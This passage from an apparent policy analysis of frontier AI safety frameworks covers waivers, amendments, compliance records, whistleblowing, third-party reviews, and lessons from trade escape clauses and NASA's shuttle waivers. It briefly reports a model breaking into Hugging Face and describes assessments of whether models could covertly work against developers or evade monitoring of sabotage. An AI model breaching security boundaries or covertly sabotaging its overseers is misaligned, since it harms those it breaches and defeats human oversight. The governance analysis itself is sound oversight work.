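OpenAI has instead changed its practice before amending the text of its framework. It used to monitor mainly its internal coding agents and its largest training runs. It wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring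 system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

These rules are stricter than the old ones and expensive to follow. But they aren't in OpenAI's framework yet, so the company can drop them without amending it. eWeek asked whether the next version of the framework would make them permanent.

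On a suspicious reading, OpenAI began rewriting its strictest rule just as the rule was about to apply. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that the existing version requires a pause in development at the Critical threshold, and a new version could remove that requirement.

So far the evidence doesn't support this reading very well. OpenAI didn't loosen the text before releasing Astra, and it classified the model as Critical under the April 2025 version. The new text should add the missing standard for Critical safeguards, which will make the purpose of the rewrite clearer. The rewrite will look like a correction if OpenAI keeps the duty to halt and sets a standard that Astra's safeguards might fail. If OpenAI instead drops the duty and adopts the protections Astra already had as the standard, it will have written the rule to fit the model.

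### Delaying a looser rule

One remedy is to delay looser rules but apply stricter ones immediately. A 90-day delay would have moved the start of Anthropic's insider change to 12 August 2025 without weakening the reasons for it. To release Opus 4 in May, Anthropic would have had to meet the wider standard, use the interim measures its policy allowed, or admit to an exception.

The delay before an amendment takes effect has to be longer than the time it takes to comply. Heron's engineers need two months to fix the filter, so if amendments take effect after 30 days, the company can release Heron a month sooner by changing the rule. If they take effect after 90 days, fixing the filter is faster, and the company has no reason to amend the rule for Heron's sake.

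A developer could instead apply whatever rule was in force when a model first reached an evaluation trigger. This would work better for a model whose release is delayed by several months, because the developer couldn't get a looser rule by waiting. But the developer might have to keep several versions of the framework in use at once, and could be tempted to postpone a test until a new version was ready.

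Either remedy would sometimes keep a bad rule in force. If a required filter turned out to block doctors from getting urgent information about an outbreak, 90 days would be far too long to wait. The developer could grant a signed waiver for that case, with an expiry date, while the amendment was pending. The rule on delays would also need to cover changes to itself. Otherwise the developer could abolish the delay one day and loosen the safeguard the next.

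## Recording, disclosing and checking departures

Developers usually publish their amendments, so outsiders can see that a rule has changed. But a waiver, a missed test or an unapproved release can stay hidden unless someone records or reports it. Earlier departures became public through companies' own disclosures, former employees, and watchdogs that compared a release with the published rules.

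### What an exception record should contain

In an exception record, a developer states that it is departing from its framework and explains why. Someone who took no part in the decision should be able to check the record a year later.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text that developers may copy, includes a commitment to keep detailed records throughout a model's life. Such records would probably include the test results and approvals behind an exception, but a reviewer would have to know where to look. A separate record puts everything in one place. For Heron's sixty-day waiver, it could look like this:

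| Entry | Heron's record | What a reader can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Every product needs a filter that testers can't reliably get round (wording in force on 1 March) | Whether the company has since changed the rule |
| Departure | The programming interface opens with a filter that testers beat within a day | How far the release falls short |
| Evidence and dissent | Trial of forty novices; the safety team wants to wait for the repair | Whether the approver knew about the objections |
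| Conditions | Thirty vetted customers; staff read suspicious traffic every day | Whether the company did what it promised |
| Approver | Chief executive, with a note of any bonus tied to the launch | Who answers for the decision, and what they stood to gain |
| Dates | Signed 1 March, expires 30 April | Whether the exception ended on time |
| Outcome | Date of the repair, and any misuse that staff found | Whether the reasons held up |

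The developer should fill in the record of a departure before the release, leaving only the outcome for later. If it writes the record afterwards, it already knows whether anything went wrong and can choose reasons that fit the result.

Some departures happen by accident, such as when a developer finishes a test late, so no one requests or signs an approval for them. A developer finds these only by comparing what it did with what its framework required, as Anthropic did in 2024.

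### Anthropic's four shortfalls

Anthropic found the four shortfalls it admitted in October 2024 by reviewing its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It gave an explanation for each one and changed its policy or practice in response:

| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | The extra days let staff get better at drawing out the model's abilities | A clearer definition of the interval, now six months |
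| It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy | The new tasks were a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and the old wording was ambiguous | Clearer wording, and a plan to resolve such ambiguities earlier |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | The risk of seriously underestimating the model was low | Systematic tracking of these gaps |
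| It hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin | Nobody could predict the margin with confidence | The new policy acknowledges the problem and asks for informal estimates |

Anthropic judged that all four departures posed minimal risk. That judgment is easy to accept for the three-day delay, but the missing testing techniques could have mattered more. They included best-of-N, in which the tester keeps the best of the model's several attempts at a task, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.

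Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer will keep trying, so a single-attempt test could make the model look much safer than it is.

Anthropic said that its internal report on the model's capabilities disclosed these limitations. But the company didn't tell the public which tests they affected, how much the scores rose once staff added the techniques, or which domain had no safety margin, so readers had to take its view of the risk largely on trust.

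The company drew two lessons from the review. It needed more flexible policies, and it needed to get better at tracking its own compliance.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft's early test of its Bing chatbot in India came to light differently. OpenAI had no published framework at the time. The test allegedly departed from an arrangement under which a safety board set up by Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed new models before release.

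The test itself was public. In February 2023, after the new Bing alarmed users by declaring its love for a journalist, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had been testing the chatbot publicly since November 2022, with similar problems. Fortune (2023) also reported that users in India appeared to have come across it months earlier. But the chatbot's behaviour in India doesn't prove that it was running on GPT-4 at the time. In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed only that the Bing preview had used GPT-4 for the previous five weeks, or since early February (Fortune, 2023).

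Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April 2024, made the allegation about the safety board public that June in a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft started the test without the board's approval. He said the board then learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving oddly, and that it did nothing to stop a wider release.

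Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this in the same story. He said that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The denial made the claim look weak. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the story and noted that Microsoft disputed it.

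Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation, published on 7 April 2026, that drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to the investigation, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without clearance from the joint board, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. By this account, Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally, and Microsoft later confirmed it.

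Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but the later reporting supports its main point. The allegation still took about nineteen months to become public, and the fuller account took nearly two more years. A dated record of which model Microsoft used and who approved it could have settled the dispute quickly. But OpenAI couldn't have produced a complete record alone, because Microsoft ran the test. A developer that lets partners release its models needs them to report departures too.

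### How staff can report a departure

Employees are often the first to notice a departure. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, they can report possible noncompliance anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation.

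The choice of recipient matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves releases and interprets the policy. An employee who thinks a release broke the rules may well be complaining about that officer's decision. In that case, the policy requires at least one recipient to be a board member. It has no such requirement for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

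Anthropic revised its separate noncompliance procedure internally in February 2026 and published the revision on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route should help in borderline cases, because an engineer who isn't sure whether a late test counts as a breach may be willing to ask but not to accuse a colleague.

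AIWI, which analysed the procedure when Anthropic published it, stressed that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic says other policies, which weren't public at the time, deal with other misconduct. AIWI also thought that outside research partners and organisations that test the models could probably use the procedure.

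A channel for reporting breaches doesn't cover every exception. If Heron's chief executive is allowed to sign waivers, an employee who considers one reckless has no breach to report. The open letter that Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published in June 2024 asked for an anonymous process for raising any safety-related concern. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

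Employees also need to be free to speak after they leave. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, would drop the clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it. Anthropic now promises not to impose such clauses in a way that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

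These promises matter more than they would in most industries. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised the group, pointed out that traditional whistleblower protections typically cover reports of illegal activity. A company can depart from a voluntary framework without breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have only the company's promise to rely on.

### What reaches the board and the public

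Anthropic's management updates the board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, including those that proved unfounded. If management confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may choose to tell the public.

Quarterly updates are enough to spot a pattern, such as tests that keep finishing late, but a short exception such as Heron's sixty-day waiver could begin and expire between two updates. A developer that grants waivers would therefore need to tell its board about each one when it signs the waiver.

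The public generally learns of a noteworthy deviation only from the next Risk Report, which may be six months away. Since July 2026, each report has covered the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If a protection fails the day after that date, the report may come out a month later without mentioning the failure, and the next one may take another six months. The public could therefore wait almost seven months to hear about it, by which time the company may have repaired the fault and replaced the model.

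Management also decides which cases are noteworthy. As a partial check, Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, it promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. It now gives most of them a lightly redacted copy because some details are too sensitive to share so widely. In the same revision, it promised to disclose every redaction in the public version and briefly explain why where it can.

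### Third-party compliance reviews

All of these channels depend on the company to investigate itself. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, proposed that an independent third party check whether a developer follows its own framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. A developer can therefore pass a compliance review even if its framework is weak.

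One paper compared six kinds of reviewer and found that none had all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and handling confidential information, but they know little about advanced AI. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but had never done a compliance review. The paper therefore suggests that an accounting firm lead the review and hire AI specialists as subcontractors.

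The reviewer's access matters at least as much. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four tiers, from the least to the most intrusive. Applied to Heron's waiver, they would reveal quite different things:

| Tier | Examples | What a reviewer could learn about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who had the power to sign, and whether the board knew |
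| Procedural | Approval emails, internal reports | Whether the chief executive signed before the release |
| Operational | Staff interviews, observation of daily work | Whether anyone really reads the suspicious traffic |
| Technical | System logs, tests of the model | Who used the interface, and how often the filter failed |

The least demanding version they describe uses only the structural tier. The company schedules the review whenever it likes, doesn't have to delay anything because of the findings, and publicly acknowledges only that a review took place. Heron's developer could pass such a review even if nobody had looked at the traffic. The fullest version uses all four tiers and breaks the framework down into specific controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. The company must delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. It publishes a summary and shares the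 details privately with governments and major customers.

Reviews take money and staff time, and lawyers may have to supervise what reviewers see. Some of these costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. Reviewers can also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room.

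Reviewers may also reach the wrong conclusion. They have a reason to be lenient if they want the company to hire them again. To reduce this conflict of interest, the company can avoid reviewers who also sell it other services, such as consulting or model evaluations. Employees may keep quiet if they fear retaliation or have a financial stake in the release. Private interviews and anonymous surveys can help with this.

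Compliance with vague rules is harder to check. A reviewer can establish whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received a Safeguards Report and whether the chief executive made a decision, but would struggle to establish that the safeguards failed a standard as loose as "sufficiently minimize". Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments that are too vague to check. Such a list would be useful even if the company met all its other commitments, because outsiders would learn which promises they can't hold it to.

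The paper recommends a review every twelve months, even in the fullest version of its proposal. That suits routine compliance but not short exceptions. If Heron's developer signed its waiver just after one review, the next would come about ten months after the waiver had expired. The paper also discusses reviews triggered by events such as a release or an incident, and says companies are likely to resist them because they could delay a launch. The use of an exception would be a sensible trigger for a much smaller review, covering only the record of that exception and the promises in it.

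### Anthropic's two outside reviews

Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, have both committed to compliance reviews. About once a year, a third party is to assess whether Anthropic followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could find, for example, that the chief executive never approved a Risk Report, but not that the report's argument was poor. METR's main objections to the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 concerned the quality of the evidence, so a procedural review could have missed them.

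In a separate external review, reviewers receive the Risk Report with almost no redactions and judge its reasoning, its conclusions and whether the public redactions are fair. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic must commission this review whenever a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public can't judge the conclusions.

Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust binding powers over these reviews. If the Trust requests a review of all or part of a Risk Report, Anthropic must carry it out, using only reviewers the Trust has approved. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's success must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Management can therefore no longer avoid a review by declining to order one, or choose a friendly reviewer by itself.

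The Trust can use the first power only if it knows there is something to ask about. The same version helps by requiring Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly on training, test results and protections. But the review may be private, so the public might never see the result.

### What OpenAI's assessors examine

In November 2026, shortly after California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

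- Apollo Research examines whether selected models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR carries out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one on the model's alignment and one on monitoring.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it discovers.

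The assessors examine safeguards, monitoring and OpenAI's own tests as well as model behaviour, but none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. This is consistent with how the company has described outside assessment before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of models that provide evidence about capabilities and protections, and its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines them in much the same way.

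OpenAI's list of what assessors may access, depending on the task, includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, unfinished versions of models and conversations with the engineers responsible. Homewood and colleagues would class most of this as technical and operational evidence, the most sensitive kind. The list doesn't mention board minutes or the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, which are much less dangerous to share and would show whether leadership overruled the group.

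The assessors might still come across a breach. For example, if METR found that monitoring of the largest run was too weak to detect sabotage, that would cast doubt on OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were sufficient. But the assessors would be unlikely to find out when OpenAI adopted a standard for Critical models, or whether it kept developing Astra without one. Someone would need to ask for the decisions and their dates to establish that.

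A compliance reviewer would also need to be free to publish unfavorable findings. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the page. Anthropic gives external reviewers of its Risk Reports more freedom. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

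## What keeps an exception from emptying the rule

Recording every exception makes them visible, but a developer could still make so many that its rule means little. If Heron's chief executive signed a sixty-day waiver for each new model, the public would often be using a model with a faulty filter, even if every waiver was recorded accurately.

Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in central banking and trade, where governments make promises they later have strong reasons to break. An escape clause lets a government depart from such a promise for a while without abandoning it. Their research suggests that an escape clause works only if the government loses something by using it, and that the loss can also be too large.

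### Escape clauses in central banking and trade

A government that promises low inflation may later want to let prices rise faster, because this can briefly raise output. People learn to expect it, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker also does too little in response to unexpected shocks, such as a deep recession.

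*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) showed that a government can do better by keeping the power to dismiss its central banker at a cost to itself. In an ordinary downturn, dismissal isn't worth the cost, so the banker can hold firm. In an extreme downturn it would be, so the banker gives way to avoid being dismissed. If dismissal cost nothing, the government could dictate policy every time, and appointing a banker who is tough on inflation would achieve nothing. But a banker who could never be dismissed could keep fighting inflation through a depression.

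*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) applies similar reasoning to trade. In its model, two governments agree to keep trade barriers low, but neither can predict how hard its own industries will lobby for protection. When the pressure comes, a government can keep its barriers low, raise them temporarily and pay an agreed penalty, or break the agreement, after which both countries return to high barriers permanently.

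Suppose the agreement is worth 10 a year to a government, which values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's. All the future years together are then worth 90:

10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90

Without an escape clause, the government breaks the agreement as soon as lobbying makes higher barriers worth more than 90 to it. With a penalty of 40, it can raise its barriers, pay, and return to the agreement the next year. If higher barriers are worth less than 40, it leaves them alone. (The real calculation is a little messier, because the other government will also use the clause at times, and this makes the agreement worth somewhat less than 90.)

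If the penalty for using an escape clause is close to zero, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty exceeds the agreement's value to them, they never use the clause, and a large enough shock eventually ends the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner therefore expect governments to settle on a moderate penalty. They also expect escape clauses to make agreements easier to reach, since a government risks less by signing.

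A penalty also removes the need to measure the political pressure on a government. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, studied the case in which each government alone knows how strong this pressure is. Similarly, only an AI developer really knows what a delay would cost it. A developer that has to argue for an exception has good reason to exaggerate that cost, but exaggerating gains it nothing if the exception carries a fixed penalty.

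The comparison with trade does not extend to enforcement. A government accepts the penalty voluntarily because its trading partner would otherwise retaliate. The international institution only has to check that it has done so and tell the others. A developer that writes its own framework has no such partner. Its customers may not notice an exception, and its rivals may welcome one as an excuse for their own. Someone else, such as the board, the staff or a regulator, would have to make sure the developer accepted the penalty.

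### An example with a price

Suppose a developer has a model ready to sell, but one required safeguard isn't finished. Waiting for it could cost anything from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. Releasing the model without the safeguard would cause an expected harm of 60. The developer bears 15 of this, for example through lawsuits and lost customers, and everyone else bears 45.

If the framework bans early release, the developer always waits. Count that result as 0 and compare the other rules with it.

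A free exception leaves the release decision to the developer, which then acts exactly as it would with no framework. It compares the loss from waiting with its own share of the harm and releases the model whenever the loss from waiting exceeds 15, which happens in 85% of cases. Early release is good for society only when that loss exceeds 60, and the gains in those cases are smaller than the net harm from the other early releases. The average result is about −2.1, which is worse than a ban.

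Now suppose the developer loses 45 when it uses an exception, the same as the harm to everyone else. It then releases early only if it would lose more than 60 by waiting. This happens in 40% of cases, and the average result is +8.

| Rule | Early release if waiting costs more than | Share of cases | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exception | 15 | 85% | −2.1 |
| Ban | Never | 0% | 0 |
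| Exception priced at 45 | 60 | 40% | +8 |
| Exception priced at 70 | 85 | 15% | +4.9 |
| Exception priced at 45, but another route costs 10 | 25 | 75% | +1.9 |

For any price *p* between 0 and 85, the average result is:

(1,600 − (*p* − 45)²) / 200

The result is best at a price of 45 and worsens equally fast above and below it. Below 5, the exception is worse than a ban. At 85 or above, the developer never uses the exception, so it has the same effect as a ban.

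In the last row, the developer can get the same release by amending the framework or deciding that the model never reached the threshold. If this costs it only 10 in staff time and criticism, it will never pay the official price of 45. That price then has no effect, and three quarters of models are released early.

The ban also looks safer in the table than it would be in practice, because the example assumes that the developer obeys it. Suppose the developer would abandon its framework if waiting cost more than 90. Each model has a 10% chance of causing this, so the framework has about a 35% chance of surviving ten models (0.9¹⁰). Once the framework is abandoned, every release has the average result of a free exception.

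The example treats the price as a transfer: someone else receives the 45 that the developer pays. A transfer changes what the developer does without making society poorer. If the developer had to waste 45, say on pointless paperwork, society would lose another 18 on average (40% of 45), and the result would fall from +8 to −10. Heron's developer could make a real transfer by paying its income from the unfiltered programming interface into a fund that it doesn't control.

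The example also assumes that the developer bears the whole loss from waiting, that the harm is the same every time, and that everyone knows how large it is. But customers who could have used the model bear some of the loss, and a rival may gain from the delay.

### How cheaper routes crowd out a costly one

Trade policy provides some evidence that governments choose the least burdensome exception. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade agreement from the 1940s, a government could use the escape clause to protect an industry that imports were seriously injuring, but it then had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. It could instead impose antidumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that foreign firms allegedly sell too cheaply, and these required no compensation.

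Governments used the escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and antidumping rules more than two thousand times after 1970, according to figures Rosendorff and Milner collected. Some governments also pressed exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily", which avoided the escape clause's requirements.

Cost may not explain the whole difference. The escape clause also demanded the strongest proof of injury, and other researchers thought American firms avoided it because their petitions were less likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner reply that petitions failed because granting them was so expensive for the government.

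In the trade negotiations that ended in 1994, governments banned the voluntary limits and made the escape clause easier to use by removing the right to retaliate for the first three years after a government invoked it. AI developers could take the same approach. Making waivers very burdensome will achieve little if developers can easily amend the framework or find that a model is below the threshold. It would be better to require similar evidence and approval for all three routes, and to keep the waiver procedure manageable enough that people use it.

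### When nobody knows the harm

The priced exception depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If the true harm is 80 instead of 60, and the developer still bears 15 and pays 45, the average result falls from +8 to 0. Above 80, a ban is better. Above 100, no delay in the example costs enough to justify an early release.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. An expected harm of 60 could mean a fairly certain loss of 60, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 60,000. In the second case, the developer would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so it may ignore most of the risk. Charging the price before release helps, but someone still has to estimate a very small probability. No payment can compensate people who have died, so it also makes little sense to treat the price as a transfer to the victims.

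Arms control treaties may be a closer comparison than trade. Rosendorff and Milner point out that several of the main Cold War treaties let a country withdraw after giving notice, but none seem to let it suspend its duties temporarily. They attribute this to weaker and more predictable domestic pressure. Another possible reason is that a country can do irreversible damage during a brief suspension.

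This is a reason to set a limit that no exception can cross and to allow priced exceptions only for smaller, recoverable harms below it. Heron's developer might allow a waiver for thirty vetted companies but never for publishing the model's weights, because it could not take them back. A developer under enough pressure could still abandon such a limit, but it is less likely to abandon a few absolute rules than a framework that forbids every departure, including harmless ones.

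### The waivers before Challenger

NASA's space shuttle programme had a formal waiver procedure, which investigators examined closely after two fatal accidents. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, keeping in hot gas that could destroy the shuttle if it leaked. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first O-ring had never sealed and that gas had started to erode the second. The first ring had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the 0.090 inches they had calculated as the maximum.

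The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had placed a launch constraint on the next flight and all later ones. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. But Mulloy could waive the constraint, and he did for every flight. He had issued six consecutive waivers by January 1986, when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch with seven people aboard.

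Mulloy told the commission that before each flight, staff checked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". But every damaged O-ring adds to that experience, so if a shuttle returns safely with some erosion, similar erosion looks more acceptable next time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People get used to a departure from the original standard until they no longer see it as one.

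Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses Vaughan's study of the accident, published ten years later. She found that many apparent violations, including the waivers, had followed NASA's own rules. A compliance review might therefore have found little wrong with them.

O-ring damage continued during the period of the waivers. A flight in October 1985 had O-ring erosion in a nozzle joint and gas leaking past a ring elsewhere in the boosters, but nobody mentioned these problems at the top-level review for the next flight. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, testified that the booster project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never sent him the usual anomaly reports. This was easier than issuing a waiver, because a problem that isn't classified as an anomaly needs no special explanation.

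Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore, didn't know about the constraint or the six waivers, although NASA's rules required staff to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level. Officials at Thiokol, which made the boosters, also testified that they hadn't known of the constraint, even though the company's letters cited the record that contained it. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems open for more than six months. The paperwork then wrongly listed the erosion as resolved.

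The Presidential Commission found that waiving the constraints "appears to have been at the expense of flight safety". It also found that nothing in the system required all levels of management to consider them.

The waivers didn't directly cause the accident, however. Mulloy had imposed the constraint because of a nozzle joint, while the fatal leak was in a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster. One Marshall document applied the constraint to all O-ring problems, but the record that tracked field joints didn't list it. Managers had also launched in unusual cold, after Thiokol's engineers initially advised against it. Still, grounding a flight in the autumn of 1985, or telling Moore about the waivers, would have drawn attention to the O-rings while there was time to act.

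### The waivers before Columbia

In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, after a piece of foam damaged its left wing during launch. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, an article on Space.com, cites a count by the newspaper Florida Today that Columbia had launched with 1,672 waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems, twice as many as Challenger.

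A large number of waivers doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. In 2003, a member of the board investigating the accident told TIME that the waivers were "a pretty deep stack", but that many were legitimate and every launch would have some. The more worrying sign is that NASA later removed many of them as clutter and out-of-date paperwork. Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said that the remaining waivers would keep managers' attention on real problems. Managers would have found it much harder to focus on those problems with a list of 1,672 waivers.

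The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) also describes a 1999 review team that found weaknesses in how the programme tracked problems and waivers, and criticised it for using past success to justify more risk. The board found that the programme had come to tolerate foam strikes without enough engineering evidence, much as Marshall had tolerated O-ring erosion.

After the Challenger accident, NASA tried to make its safety staff more independent by creating a safety office at headquarters. But the office had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and the programmes that the staff were supposed to check still funded that work. A government audit in 1990 concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent group one of three "keys" to each launch, so that the group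 could stop a launch by refusing to turn its key.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme, with complete control over requirements "and waivers to them", Spaceflight Now reported. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, according to Warwick in Flightglobal.

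NASA's history is good evidence of how a waiver system can fail, but it doesn't show how often waivers do more harm than good. Both investigations worked backwards from a disaster, and nobody carries out a similar inquiry into waivers that prevented a pointless delay to a useful launch.

### Designing an exception that stays rare

A developer can make exceptions more burdensome by requiring outside scrutiny, a deadline and a public explanation. Each requirement also addresses a weakness in NASA's system, but each has drawbacks.

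Criteria are most useful if the developer writes them before it has a model waiting for release. Mulloy's test depended on past flights, so it became looser with every damaged O-ring. A rule that no shuttle could fly after gas had reached a second O-ring would have stayed the same. One objection is that nobody can foresee every case. Rosendorff and Milner give examples of exchange-rate agreements whose terms were too loose or too strict. Under the postwar Bretton Woods system, countries could devalue their currencies in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a phrase so vague that they devalued often. Europe's later Exchange Rate Mechanism became steadily stricter, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. As a compromise, a developer could fix the maximum risk and the required evidence in advance and leave the approver some judgment below that maximum.

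The approver should not be the person who wants the release. Mulloy was responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly, and he could lift the launch constraint he had imposed. An outsider or a board committee would have less reason to say yes, but less technical knowledge. An approver who loses nothing when a release is delayed may also refuse too often. In the worked example, always refusing would lose the average gain of 8. This is a reason to give the approver good technical staff and clear criteria. Its budget should not come from the people it checks, as the budgets of NASA's safety offices did.

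An expiry date stops waivers from piling up unnoticed, as they seem to have done before Columbia. But expiry alone would not have helped Challenger, since each of Mulloy's waivers covered only one flight and he simply issued another. To renew a waiver, the developer should have to make a new case that includes whatever it has learned since the last one. Expiry also becomes awkward once customers rely on a product. After sixty days, thirty companies might have built Heron into their software, and switching it off could do real damage. The developer should tell customers the expiry date before they start using Heron, and have a safer model ready to replace it.

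Compensating measures reduce the harm itself, so they can be worth more than a well-chosen price. If vetting Heron's customers halved the expected harm from 60 to 30, early release would be good for society whenever the loss from waiting exceeded 30. The best possible average result would rise from +8 to +24.5, before subtracting the cost of vetting. But people may trust a substitute that doesn't work. Mulloy's case for flying relied partly on a higher-pressure leak test that was supposed to guarantee that the first O-ring could seal. The test blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. According to the Presidential Commission, the share of flights with damaged nozzle O-rings rose from 12% to 56% when NASA first raised the test pressure, and to 88% after it raised the pressure again. Developers should test a substitute as thoroughly as the safeguard it replaces.

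Disclosure makes an exception embarrassing and lets people outside the project object. Moore could not question six waivers because he had never heard of them. But a detailed public notice that Heron's filter is weak would show attackers where to look, and fear of bad publicity might push executives to quietly amend the rule instead. The developer can tell its board everything immediately, publish the fact of the exception and its expiry date, and withhold the technical details until engineers have repaired the filter.

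Finally, the developer can limit how often it grants the same exception. If NASA had allowed Mulloy two waivers for the same problem and required Moore's approval for a third, Moore would have learned about the O-rings four flights before Challenger's last. A strict limit may block an exception just when it would be most justified, and a developer could restart the count by describing the old problem as a new one. Sending repeated requests to a higher authority is therefore better than banning them outright.

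## How regulators grant exceptions under a licence

NASA's booster manager could waive a launch constraint that he had imposed himself, but a company that runs a nuclear plant or an airline in the United States normally has to ask its regulator for an exception first. Written rules set out what the company must prove and what it must do if the regulator refuses.

### Four routes in nuclear power

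The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and can renew the licence for up to 20 more. The operator must obey the NRC's general regulations as well as the conditions of its own licence. It has four ways to depart from them:

| Route | What changes | When the public hears | Time limit | If the NRC refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | One operator is free of a regulation | Often only after the decision | None in the exemption rule | The regulation applies |
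| Licence amendment | The licence itself | Normally before, with 30 days for comments | Permanent unless it says otherwise | The old condition applies |
| Enforcement discretion | Nothing, but the NRC holds off enforcing a condition | After the decision | Usually up to five days | The operator complies, which may mean shutting down |
| Emergency departure | Nothing | After the event | The emergency | The operator doesn't need permission |

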